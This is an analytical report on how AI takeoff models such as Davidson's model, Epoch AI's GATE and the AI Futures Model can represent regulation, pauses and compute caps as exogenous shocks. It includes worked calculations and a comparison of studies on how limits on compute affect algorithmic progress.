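# Regulation, Pauses and Public Backlash as External Shocks in AI Takeoff Models

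## How takeoff models work and why they contain no politics

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing some of people's mental work to doing nearly all of it, while also speeding up the research that improves AI. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast that happens. The user enters numbers, including how much money goes into AI chips, how much chips and algorithms improve for each extra unit of research, and how much computation it would take to train an AI that could replace human workers. The model then produces curves and dates, such as the year in which AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work and the year in which it can do all of it.

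A law, a moratorium or public anger could change those curves, but the models don't simulate any of them. An analyst who wants to know what a two-year freeze on AI research would do has to add the freeze by hand as an exogenous shock, which is a change whose timing and size don't depend on anything the model computes. How well this edit represents the real event depends on what the model already contained and on who in the model makes the decisions.

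Three models show the range of designs. The Full Takeoff Model comes from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It had already coded Davidson's model and put it online, as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. The December 2025 AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*.

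### Effective compute

All three models track AI progress with one quantity, effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. If the algorithms of 2025 get as much out of one FLOP as those of 2020 got out of ten, then each FLOP in 2025 counts as ten. For the largest training run (the computation that goes into making one model), Davidson writes

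effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent,

where "software" stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. Because the three factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the long text behind Davidson's summary, has a worked example. Let spending grow at 30 percent a year, FLOP per dollar at 40 and software at 40. Effective compute then grows at 110 percent. If full automation needs a million times more of it than some weaker AI did, the wait is ln(1,000,000) / 1.1, or about 13 years.

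Epoch AI's modelers cite measurements in which the computation needed to reach a fixed test score halves every 9 to 16 months. Their model also assumes that a better algorithm gets more out of every chip already running, while a better chip design helps only with chips not yet bought.

Combining progress into one number has drawbacks. Epoch AI's modelers concede that an algorithm that does an old task with less compute and an algorithm that makes a new task possible look the same on this scale. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a referee of Davidson's report objected to multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats its predecessor by a margin that widens as the training run grows. The referee calculated that between a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 10³⁶, simple multiplication would understate the gain from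 that one invention by a factor of about 150. If the referee is right, a limit on physical compute also reduces the value of better algorithms, and a model that multiplies the two will understate the limit's effect.

### Three loops, and who decides

A quantity is endogenous when the model computes it and exogenous when the modeler supplies it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* treats capital, compute and the level of automation as endogenous, since the model calculates their values at each time step from the previous one. It treats the size of the workforce and the general productivity of the economy as exogenous.

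Each turn of Davidson's loop starts with the largest training run so far. Its effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. His best guess is that AI needs 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms to perform 20 percent of tasks and 10³⁶ to perform them all. Automation then raises output in the general economy, chip research and research on algorithms. If AI takes over half the tasks in one of these areas, people move to the other half, which doubles output. AIs soon far outnumber the people they replaced, which can raise output up to four times further before the tasks that still need humans limit it. More research improves chips and algorithms, and a richer economy has more to spend on chips, so the next training run is larger.

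Davidson fixes the growth rates of investment in this loop himself, so no actor in the model chooses how much to invest. Labor and capital for chip research grow at about 4 percent a year until the world "wakes up" to AI's potential, and at about 17 percent afterwards. After wake-up, world spending on chips doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run roughly triples each year until it hits a ceiling. He calls these assumptions "hacky". Wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, so the start of the investment boom depends on AI capability, but its pace does not. The model has this threshold for investors but none for legislators or voters, though one could add it in much the same way.

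The step from 20 percent automation to 100 percent takes about five years with Davidson's best guesses, and about twelve with the feedback from AI automation switched off. Across 10,000 runs with varied inputs, the median was roughly three years, and a tenth of the runs took longer than 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, which is now outdated because compute has grown and algorithms have improved faster since 2023 than he expected. The model's structure has held up better, and GATE uses much of it.

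GATE's loop has an AI module, an automation module and a model of the whole economy. Money goes into chips and into research on hardware and algorithms. For algorithms, Epoch AI's modelers use the equation

growth rate of S = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ,

in which S is software efficiency, I is research spending and θ sets how productive research is overall. When φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The exponent λ governs how much extra progress extra money buys. Chips face a different brake: the faster the world tries to expand its stock of them, the more each one costs.

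The resulting effective compute is split between training, which widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference (running finished models), which determines the number of "digital workers". Within limits, one can substitute for the other. In one example from the paper, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP can match one trained with 10³¹ FLOP if it is allowed a hundred times the normal running time. Automating tasks raises output, which funds the next round of investment.

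In GATE, a benevolent social planner decides how large that round is. At every moment the planner divides output between consumption and the various kinds of investment to maximize the present value of all future consumption, with perfect foresight in the basic version. Investment is therefore endogenous, which is the main advance over Davidson. The planner is the closest thing to a government in any of the three models, but it directs all investment in a single world economy and nobody opposes it. Its objective includes only consumption, so fear of a catastrophe gives it no reason to slow down.

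The AI Futures Model has a much smaller loop, contained within one leading AI project. Growth in the project's chips and staff is an outside input. The project runs experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and better algorithms combined with more training compute yield a more capable AI. That AI first takes over coding and later takes over choosing which experiments to run, a skill the modelers call research taste. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, so success in the lab does not bring in more money for chips as it does in the other two models.

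The milestones reflect this narrower view. The Automated Coder is an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding work. To estimate when it arrives, the modelers extrapolate the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and then guess how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage. A much later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modelers say their conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough. Some simulated runs go from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the software feedback fizzles and further progress has to wait for more compute. A shock to the chip supply would matter most in those runs.

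### Where regulation appears in the modelers' own documents

The Automated Coder and TED-AI are defined by what AI can do, whether or not anyone outside the lab is allowed to use it. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* makes the same distinction explicit by separating capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, the speed at which AI changes the world. Regulation enters on the impact side. Any forecast of impact needs additional assumptions, including how much regulation will delay AI's effects, so he trusts those forecasts less. At the extreme, he imagines regulations that keep AI out of the economy almost entirely, with almost no sign of it in economic statistics, until a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, suddenly disempowers humanity.

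The separation is clean only if regulation leaves AI research and chipmaking alone, because those sectors feed back into AI capability. Davidson expects that it mostly will, since neither sector deals with the public and both should therefore face fewer regulations and less backlash from customers who distrust AI. This is plausible for customers, but it doesn't cover actions by others, such as a town that refuses a data center or a government that licenses training runs.

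He is more careful about deliberate restraint. When he adjusts the model's results by judgment, he makes takeoff about 30 percent longer to allow for ordinary delays in building and deploying AI, but he says he is not allowing for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as holding back deployment for more than six months out of concern about catastrophe. His estimate that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that matches human professionals also assumes no such effort.

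Even ordinary delays may change the shape of a takeoff as well as slow it. In the fastest scenarios, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before. Davidson's referee pointed out that such growth is possible only if the gap between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks toward zero. If the gap has a minimum length, the acceleration cannot continue indefinitely. The referee had the reorganization of work in mind, but a mandatory safety review of fixed length would also set a minimum, provided it applied to the models a lab uses for its own research. Davidson's model cannot show this effect because it has no variable for the gap.

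Epoch AI's modelers are the most explicit about what is missing. In the limitations section of *GATE* they write that a single planner leaves out strategic behavior among AI firms, and that the assumption of coordinated, welfare-maximizing investment may misrepresent both the pace and the pattern of progress. The model cannot show a dominant firm withholding a capability or a threatened one rushing it out. Rules against automating certain occupations, with lawyers and judges as the examples, appear among the features that later versions may include. They appear there as one more bottleneck on growth, in the same sentence as technical points about how goods and tasks complement one another. That is regulation as friction, with no regulator behind it who might react to what AI does. (GATE's users can already impose taxes, subsidies or a cap on training runs, but they have to choose these themselves.)

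The large corrections to the AI Futures Model are also technical rather than political. One of its builders moved his median date for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

### Why the modelers leave politics out

The reason Epoch AI's modelers give most plainly for using a single planner is that it keeps the model tractable. One planner with one objective is a single optimization problem, which is hard but solvable. If the model instead has several firms, each guessing what the others will do, it becomes a game, and the modeler has to choose the rules before computing anything. Using a planner avoids what they call "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", but it leaves the model without prices, wages or interest rates, and so with fewer ways to check it against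 real markets. A legislature would be even harder to add than a second firm, because economists at least have a conventional guess at what a firm maximizes.

Modelers also lack the data to include politics. *GATE* concludes that very little evidence exists to pin down many of its key parameters, including the returns to research and how easily AI can replace human labor, even though these are well studied. Davidson could estimate the returns to chip research from past spending and past gains in FLOP per dollar. It is hard to find a comparable record for the chance that a parliament halts AI research once AI can do 40 percent of office work, because no parliament has ever faced that question, so any number a modeler used would be a guess.

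The last reason is that a forecast without policy is a useful baseline, because we can't say what a pause would achieve without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Davidson comes close to this position when he sets deliberate slowdowns aside. His referee compared the whole exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, but still valued it as something definite to criticize and check against events. On this reading, the models estimate how fast takeoff would be if nobody made a special effort to stop it.

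That defense is reasonable, but it requires a baseline free of policy, and Davidson's baseline already includes some. He based his estimate of how fast chip production could expand after wake-up partly on the growth of munitions production in wartime. He based his estimate of research spending on chips partly on American defense and space research after the Second World War. Those were among the largest government mobilizations of the twentieth century. His growth rates therefore already reflect something like a state that wants the technology and pays for it, and an analyst who adds a hostile government to the model leaves that support in the baseline.

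## Writing a policy as a change to a parameter

Takeoff models consist of stocks, growth rates and limits, and an analyst studying a new law has to decide which of these it changes. If protesters stop a large data center, the analyst could model this as a one-time loss of chips, as slower growth of the chip stock from then on, or as a higher price for every chip the lab still buys. All three are reasonable readings of the event, but they produce different takeoffs.

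A full description of the shock includes which variable changes, by how much, from what date and for how long. It also covers what happens when the policy ends and whether the decision-makers in the model know about it beforehand.

### Choosing the variable and the size

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), contains some of the clearest translations of policies into parameter changes. Gan models one frontier lab that divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and rewrites six proposed rules, mostly as limits on these shares. Two of the six are kinds of "pause". One stops both kinds of research and gives all the compute to serving customers, while the other stops only capability research and gives its compute to safety research. If a bill orders a pause without specifying which kind, the analyst has to choose one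 to model.

Next to each rule, Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce it. A minimum share for safety research requires someone to check how the lab classifies its computation, and a ceiling on catastrophe risk requires someone to measure the risk. This is a good habit because an analyst can change any number in a model, including one that no inspector could measure.

The analyst can also fix the result and have the model compute the policy needed to reach it. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS 2025) publishes climate scenarios for central banks and financial supervisors. Its modelers set a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and use models to compute the carbon price that would achieve it. That price represents the overall strictness of policy and need not match any proposed tax. The International Energy Agency instead uses the carbon price as an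 input. In a takeoff model, an analyst using the first approach would require that full automation not arrive before 2040 and compute how tight a cap on training runs would have to be. An analyst using the second would enter the cap and compute when full automation arrives. The first approach shows how strict a policy must be to meet a goal, but it gives no reason to expect that a government would go that far.

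Modelers rarely set the size of the shock to the number in the statute. In several of its scenarios, NGFS assumes that countries with net-zero targets follow through on only 80 percent of them. Other policies have no counterpart in the models, so the modelers use a proxy. For example, they represent an efficiency standard for appliances as a general cut in energy use.

Gan's calibration depends on a proxy for one policy. The AI Futures Project judged that a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. To express this regime with the model's variables, Gan writes it as a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which the lab's compute does not grow. From this he infers that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later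 danger, and he measures every other level of research productivity against that figure. Gan calls the translation a modeling assumption, and the figure would probably have been different if he had written the regime as a permanent slowdown.

### Dates, duration and reversal

A model's time step limits which policies it can represent. *GATE* normally moves forward one year at a time, so a six-month pause is too short to represent unless the user rescales the model. The climate models behind the NGFS scenarios use steps of five to ten years. Gan's model works in months, which is necessary because the whole takeoff lasts a year and a half.

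A policy can start at a date or at a level of capability. A law that takes effect in January 2030 arrives late in a fast takeoff and early in a slow one, while a law that takes effect once AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks arrives at the same stage in both. With a capability threshold, the model computes the timing, as it does for the investors' wake-up in Davidson's model, so the policy is no longer a purely exogenous shock.

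Analysts need to model the end of a policy as carefully as its start. When a limit on chip purchases expires, labs can buy freely again, but they don't automatically have the chips they would have bought in the meantime. The analyst has to decide whether compute resumes its old growth rate from a lower level or jumps back to its old path. Modelers of pauses disagree about what builds up while a restriction lasts, and their views affect the model's results through this choice.

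### GATE's policy levers

*GATE* names three levers for its users: a cap on large training runs, a tax on hardware, and a research wedge that can act as a tax or a subsidy.

The cap applies only to training, so the planner can keep buying chips to run more copies of existing models. It therefore slows AI's spread to new kinds of work much more than its use in work it can already do. The cap's effect also depends heavily on whether it is defined to count better algorithms toward the limit.

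A hardware tax slows the growth of the chip stock, which training and inference share. An analyst could write a 25 percent tax as a one-fifth cut in the computation each dollar buys.

That treats the tax as pure waste, though. A real government spends the money it collects. If GATE included that spending, chips would cost the economy exactly as much as before, and the planner would have no reason to buy fewer. Taxes change what firms do because a firm that pays a tax doesn't get the revenue. GATE's planner owns everything, so it would both pay the tax and get the revenue.

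For research spending, the wedge gets around the problem by misleading the planner. A wedge above one is a factor that makes research look less productive than it is, so the planner buys less of it, much as a taxed firm would. A wedge below one resembles a subsidy. Epoch AI's modelers introduced the wedge for another purpose, to imitate firms that capture only part of the benefit of their discoveries. The same wedge applies to research on chips and on algorithms, so a user can't tax one and subsidize the other.

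In the documentation for GATE's online version, Epoch AI warns that the model's numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative patterns. Strange results may also come from errors in the optimizer, the routine that searches for the planner's best plan, so Epoch AI suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a result holds. The warning matters especially for policy runs, because an analyst measures the effect of a cap as the difference between two runs, and an error in either run will look like an effect of the cap.

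### Announced policies and surprises

GATE's optimizer chooses every year's investment at once. It makes five choices for each year, such as how much output to put into chips, and covers about 160 years so that the results for the first 80 are dependable. It starts from a guess at all 800 or so numbers and adjusts them together until the value of consumption stops rising. If a user enters a cap for 2030, the optimizer therefore takes it into account when choosing investment for 2026.

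A planner with this much foresight will rearrange investment before the cap begins. If the cap exempts existing models, the planner has a reason to rush a very large training run through in 2029. The planner also has a reason to buy fewer chips in 2028 if their main use would have been the still larger runs of 2031. The rush raises capability before the cap and the smaller chip order lowers it, so an announced restriction could speed up AI for a year or two if the rush has the larger effect. If the cap also covers existing models, the planner no longer has this reason to rush.

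Climate modelers have found large effects of this kind. In a talk on the announcement of climate policies, Bauer (2014) cited one study in which emissions fell ten years earlier and another in which the initial carbon price dropped from $27 to $17 a ton. Those studies looked at the demand side, where people decide whether to build another coal plant. Owners of coal and oil have the opposite incentive, to sell as much as they can before the policy takes effect. Bauer argued that an assessment has to include both reactions.

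To model a surprise, the analyst has to keep the policy out of the planner's problem until the news arrives. The analyst runs the model without the policy, stops at that date, records the state of the economy, and solves again from there with the policy included. Dynare, a program economists use to solve models of this type, automates the procedure. In its example file *perfect_foresight_expectation_errors.mod*, people plan as if they knew the future and recompute their plans when an unexpected shock hits. *Perfect Foresight with Expectation Errors*, a thread on Dynare's user forum, explains that if the news comes in period 9, the old run's values for period 8 become the starting point of the new run. The finished path follows the original plan, which assumed no policy, through period 8 and the new plan from period 9.

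GATE has no such feature. Its developers considered letting a mistaken planner solve the problem again every year and be "constantly surprised", but this would have required much more computation, and they did not build it. A user could do it manually by copying the chip stock, the efficiency of chips and algorithms, the capital stock and the largest training run so far into the starting values of a new run. Even this is awkward, because GATE's listed range for initial world output is $105 trillion to $115 trillion, and two years of ordinary 3 percent growth from the default of $110 trillion would exceed it.

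The analyst should date a surprise from when people learn of the policy. For a cap that a legislature passes in 2028 and that takes effect in 2030, this means solving the model again from 2028, which gives the planner two years to prepare. An emergency order that follows an accident gives the planner no time. NGFS's Delayed Transition scenario is similarly abrupt. Countries keep their current policies until 2030 and then tighten them enough to hold warming below 2°C, a change that NGFS calls "unanticipated and therefore disruptive".

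On its *General questions* page for users, the NGFS acknowledges that assuming perfect foresight and optimal behavior biases its models' carbon prices downward, though other simplifications bias them upward. The same downward bias is likely in takeoff models, because regulation will look cheaper for a planner who anticipated it than for a company that has already signed the contracts for its next data center.

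Real investors are in between, since they usually suspect that a law may come but are unsure when. In GCAM, one of the NGFS climate models, people invest without knowing the future, so their expectations can turn out wrong. GATE has an optional feature that comes closer to modeling this suspicion. The planner starts out unsure whether AI will eventually do all tasks or level off at some lower share, so it invests more cautiously and rules out wrong possibilities as evidence comes in. Epoch AI's modelers had technical doubts in mind, but a ceiling on the share of tasks could equally represent a ban on automating the rest. However, the true course in GATE always leads to full automation, so the feature can represent investors who fear a ban only if the ban never comes.

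### A worked edit

Foresight makes no difference in a model where nobody plans investment. Gan's is one, and its law of progress is simple enough to edit with a pocket calculator. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI, and it rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^(1/2).

K is the lab's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is how productive research is when the lab's best model has capability F. It rises tenfold between F = 0 and F = 1, because better models do better research. Compute doubles every 6 months, x is 0.5, and the whole path takes 18 months.

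The exponent of one half means that extra compute has diminishing returns. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent, rather than 50 percent. For the same reason, research capacity, the term (xK)^(1/2), doubles only every 12 months while compute doubles every 6. Progress still accelerates sharply because φ is rising too. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and about 3 more to cover the second half.

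Now suppose a regulation halves the growth rate of compute from the first day, so that compute doubles every 12 months and research capacity every 24. We can find the new length of the takeoff by dividing both sides of the law by φ(F) and integrating over time. The left side then depends only on the capability reached, and the right side is the research capacity accumulated so far. A takeoff therefore needs a fixed quantity of research and ends when the lab has accumulated it.

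A convenient unit is one month of research at the starting capacity. Without the regulation, capacity grows at a continuous rate of ln(2)/12, or 0.05776 a month, so in 18 months the lab accumulates

(2^(18/12) − 1) / 0.05776 ≈ 31.65 months' worth.

With the regulation the growth rate is 0.02888, and the lab needs the same 31.65. The new length T satisfies

(2^(T/24) − 1) / 0.02888 = 31.65.

This gives 2^(T/24) ≈ 1.914, so T ≈ 22.5 months. Halving the growth of compute delays TED-AI by 4.5 months, a quarter of the original 18. The delay is this short partly because the lab already owns a lot of chips at the start. If compute stopped growing altogether, the path would take 31.65 months. The tenfold rise in φ affects when the intermediate milestones arrive, but it has no effect on the new end date once the full path is set at 18 months.

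The same arithmetic shows how much the other choices matter.

| Change to the lab's compute | Months from Automated Coder to TED-AI |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0 |
| Growth rate halved from the start | 22.5 |
| Stock halved at the start, normal growth afterwards | 22.1 |
| Growth rate halved from month 12 | 18.5 |
| Growth rate halved for 12 months, then normal growth from the lower level | 21.3 |
| Growth rate halved for 12 months, then a jump back to the old path | 19.0 |

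Waiting a year before imposing the slowdown removes almost all of its effect, because by then the lab has done more than half of the research it needs and has twice the capacity to do the rest. If the slowdown lasts only the first year, the delay is either about three months or about one, depending on the assumption about reversal. The second and third rows end within two weeks of each other, but the delay builds up at different times. The lab gets a tenth of the way (F = 0.1) after 6.0 months without regulation, 6.6 months with halved growth and 8.0 months with a halved stock. The two edits are therefore not equivalent for an analyst who cares about the time available before the first dangerous models.

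All of these figures are illustrative. The 18 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project. The six-month doubling, the exponent and the tenfold rise are Gan's assumptions, and he describes the magnitudes in his scenario as judgments, not estimates. The length of the delay depends heavily on some of these figures. Gan also tests a slower takeoff of 36 months, which the halved growth rate would lengthen to about 52 months, a delay of 16 months instead of four and a half. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the original 18 months would become 26. Gan notes that the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, with 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

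The calculation also holds the research share, x, at 0.5, although a lab that is short of chips could take compute away from its customers. To keep its research on the old path, the lab would have to raise x steadily until it reached 1 at month 12, leaving nothing for customers or safety research. From then on, its research compute would grow at the halved rate, as in the fourth row of the table, and TED-AI would arrive after 18.5 months. The regulation would then delay TED-AI by about two weeks, compared with four and a half months if the lab changes nothing. No real lab would go that far, but even a partial shift would shorten the delay, possibly by taking compute from safety research as well as from customers.

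## Capping training compute and slowing its growth

A training-compute cap holds the physical compute in the largest training run constant, so capability can rise only as fast as algorithms improve. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold a year without the cap and threefold with it. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, the cap slows progress to ln(3)/ln(12), or 44 percent, of its previous rate.

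That figure holds only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate under the cap, and they might not. Researchers test new algorithms by training models, which takes chips. Some algorithms also give their full advantage only in very large training runs, so a cap could reduce the benefit of algorithms that already exist.

Slower growth in a lab's total compute leaves it fewer chips for both training and experiments, while a cap on the size of a training run still lets it use all its chips as long as no single run exceeds the cap. The two policies can therefore have quite different effects on algorithmic progress.

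### A model in which algorithms depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if experiments are the only thing that limits algorithmic research. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with 50 percent success. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

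Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation has the same form as GATE's law for algorithms, with experimental compute in place of research spending and β in place of φ.

Dividing the equation for algorithms by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

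growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If experiments grow more slowly than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of experiments the lab can run, and the growth of A slows until both rise at the same rate. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that half of this adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly.

The equation for the time horizon gives

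growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A),

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1 percent rise in training compute. If the lab divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate, g, and the result simplifies to

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

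In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a lab with a frozen stock of chips would improve its algorithms by a smaller percentage every year. This is a much harsher result than in Gan's model, whose law of progress has no term that makes ideas harder to find.

The version of the formula that separates C and E can also represent a cap on training runs alone. Whitfill and colleagues quote an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If C stops growing and E grows as before, the time horizon grows at 0.95/1.95, or 49 percent, of its old rate. On these assumptions, a hard cap on the largest run slows progress about as much as halving the growth rate of all the lab's compute.

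The model leaves out both human and AI research labor, so it excludes self-sustaining progress from software alone, in which AIs improve the algorithms that produce better AIs without any more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecasts to the period before any such feedback begins. When they include human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Leaving out human researchers therefore changes this result little, but the check does not cover a lab that can add a hundred thousand AI researchers in a month.

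### The test and the forecast

If γ is constant, log time horizon should rise linearly with log training compute among models that share the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same across model families. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They ran METR's tasks directly on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

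Whitfill and colleagues allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope then explained 91 percent of the remaining variation in 30 data points, or 95 percent when they corrected for differences in how well each model's size suited its training data. The slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives nearly three times the time horizon. The line flattens a little at the top, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

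The test supports only half of the theory. Comparing models that use the same algorithms can show how training compute affects capability, but not how experiments affect algorithms. The theory assumes this second relationship, which matters more for judging whether a chip shortage would slow algorithmic progress.

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For the years up to 2030, they used the company's spending projection, as reported by the news site The Information. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They assume that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030.

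Under this projection, AI that can do one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer. For example, AI that can do one-week tasks with 50 percent reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

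The slowdown in this scenario comes from a company's budget, not a regulator. Compute growth may also slow because larger data centers take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds a year to the lead time. An analyst who adds a cap to a straight extrapolation of past growth will therefore blame the cap for some delay that would have happened anyway.

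### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop better algorithms. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He cataloged 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original paper for each innovation to estimate the total FLOP used in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

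Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and each model was trained on one eight-chip machine. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of the nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022.

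Barnett then calculated how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. Limiting researchers to the FLOP used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Both limits are far below what a frontier lab uses, so he concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

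However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that took significant computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware capacity about 2.1-fold. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at that level might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

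His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, the earlier research that each paper built on, and unpublished work from closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These omissions make innovation seem to have required less compute than it did. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so the figures may also overstate how much was needed. The catalog also gives every innovation equal weight, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

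### Why the two results disagree

Some of the disagreement is about the time period considered. If the compute behind a typical innovation grows 2.5-fold a year, a fixed cap that allows half of today's innovations will allow a smaller share each year. Whitfill and colleagues' model behaves the same way in the long run when experimental compute stops growing. Barnett's result is most persuasive for the first few years of a cap, when researchers can still make many discoveries with the chips they have.

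The rest of the disagreement is about how much of its experimental compute a lab needs. Whitfill and colleagues count all of it as an input to progress, while Barnett counts only the experiments in the published paper. Suppose a lab runs 50 failed experiments for every successful one. If it needed those failures to find the success, Barnett's estimates are far too low. But if good researchers could have predicted most of the failures, a chip shortage would slow progress less than Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies.

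Neither dataset can settle this. OpenAI's compute, staff and capabilities all grew together, so its history doesn't show what any one of them would have done without the others. The researchers in Barnett's data mostly worked when compute was relatively abundant, and he has no comparable record of how they work when compute is scarce.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that research labor can readily replace compute in its baseline model, but hardly at all in an alternative that accounts for experiments growing along with frontier models.

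If useful experiments have to be close to frontier scale, slower chip growth would seriously hinder research. A cap on training runs might help research, because the frontier would stop growing while labs kept buying chips, so they could run more near-frontier experiments every year. Representing both policies as "less compute" would miss this difference.

Researchers could settle the dispute by measuring how much algorithmic progress falls when they have less compute and nothing else changes. One could give similar teams different compute budgets for a year and then test their algorithms in equally large training runs. The compute totals would have to include failed experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also recommends studying software progress under a shortage of compute. Barnett suggests a cheaper first step, asking researchers how their total computation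 compares with what they publish.

AI systems that do research would complicate even a good measurement made with human teams. Barnett (2026) points out in a later paper, *The Closing Window*, that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. A cap that covers only training would let such a model keep running.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

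In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, results revised in 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied how much of an algorithm's benefit depends on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. But in small models, the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total under 100-fold.

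They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest score and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 training runs gave a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold, a gain that also grows with scale, and everything else contributed about 2.6-fold. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

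This supports the objection that Davidson's referee raised to multiplying compute by efficiency. A modeler could make the efficiency term, A, a function of both time and training compute, so that when a cap freezes training compute, the part of A that comes from scaling up existing algorithms also stops growing.

A cap would remove less than 88 percent of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage was already about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, the year it was invented. A cap imposed that year would have left developers with this gain and prevented only the further increase that came with larger runs. The transformer also shows how Barnett's result and this one can both be right. Its inventors' experiments would have fit under a GPT-2-sized limit, but much of the benefit came later, in runs that a strict cap would have prohibited.

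If a method looks mediocre in a small training run but excellent in a large one, researchers who can't do the large run because of a cap may abandon it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use.

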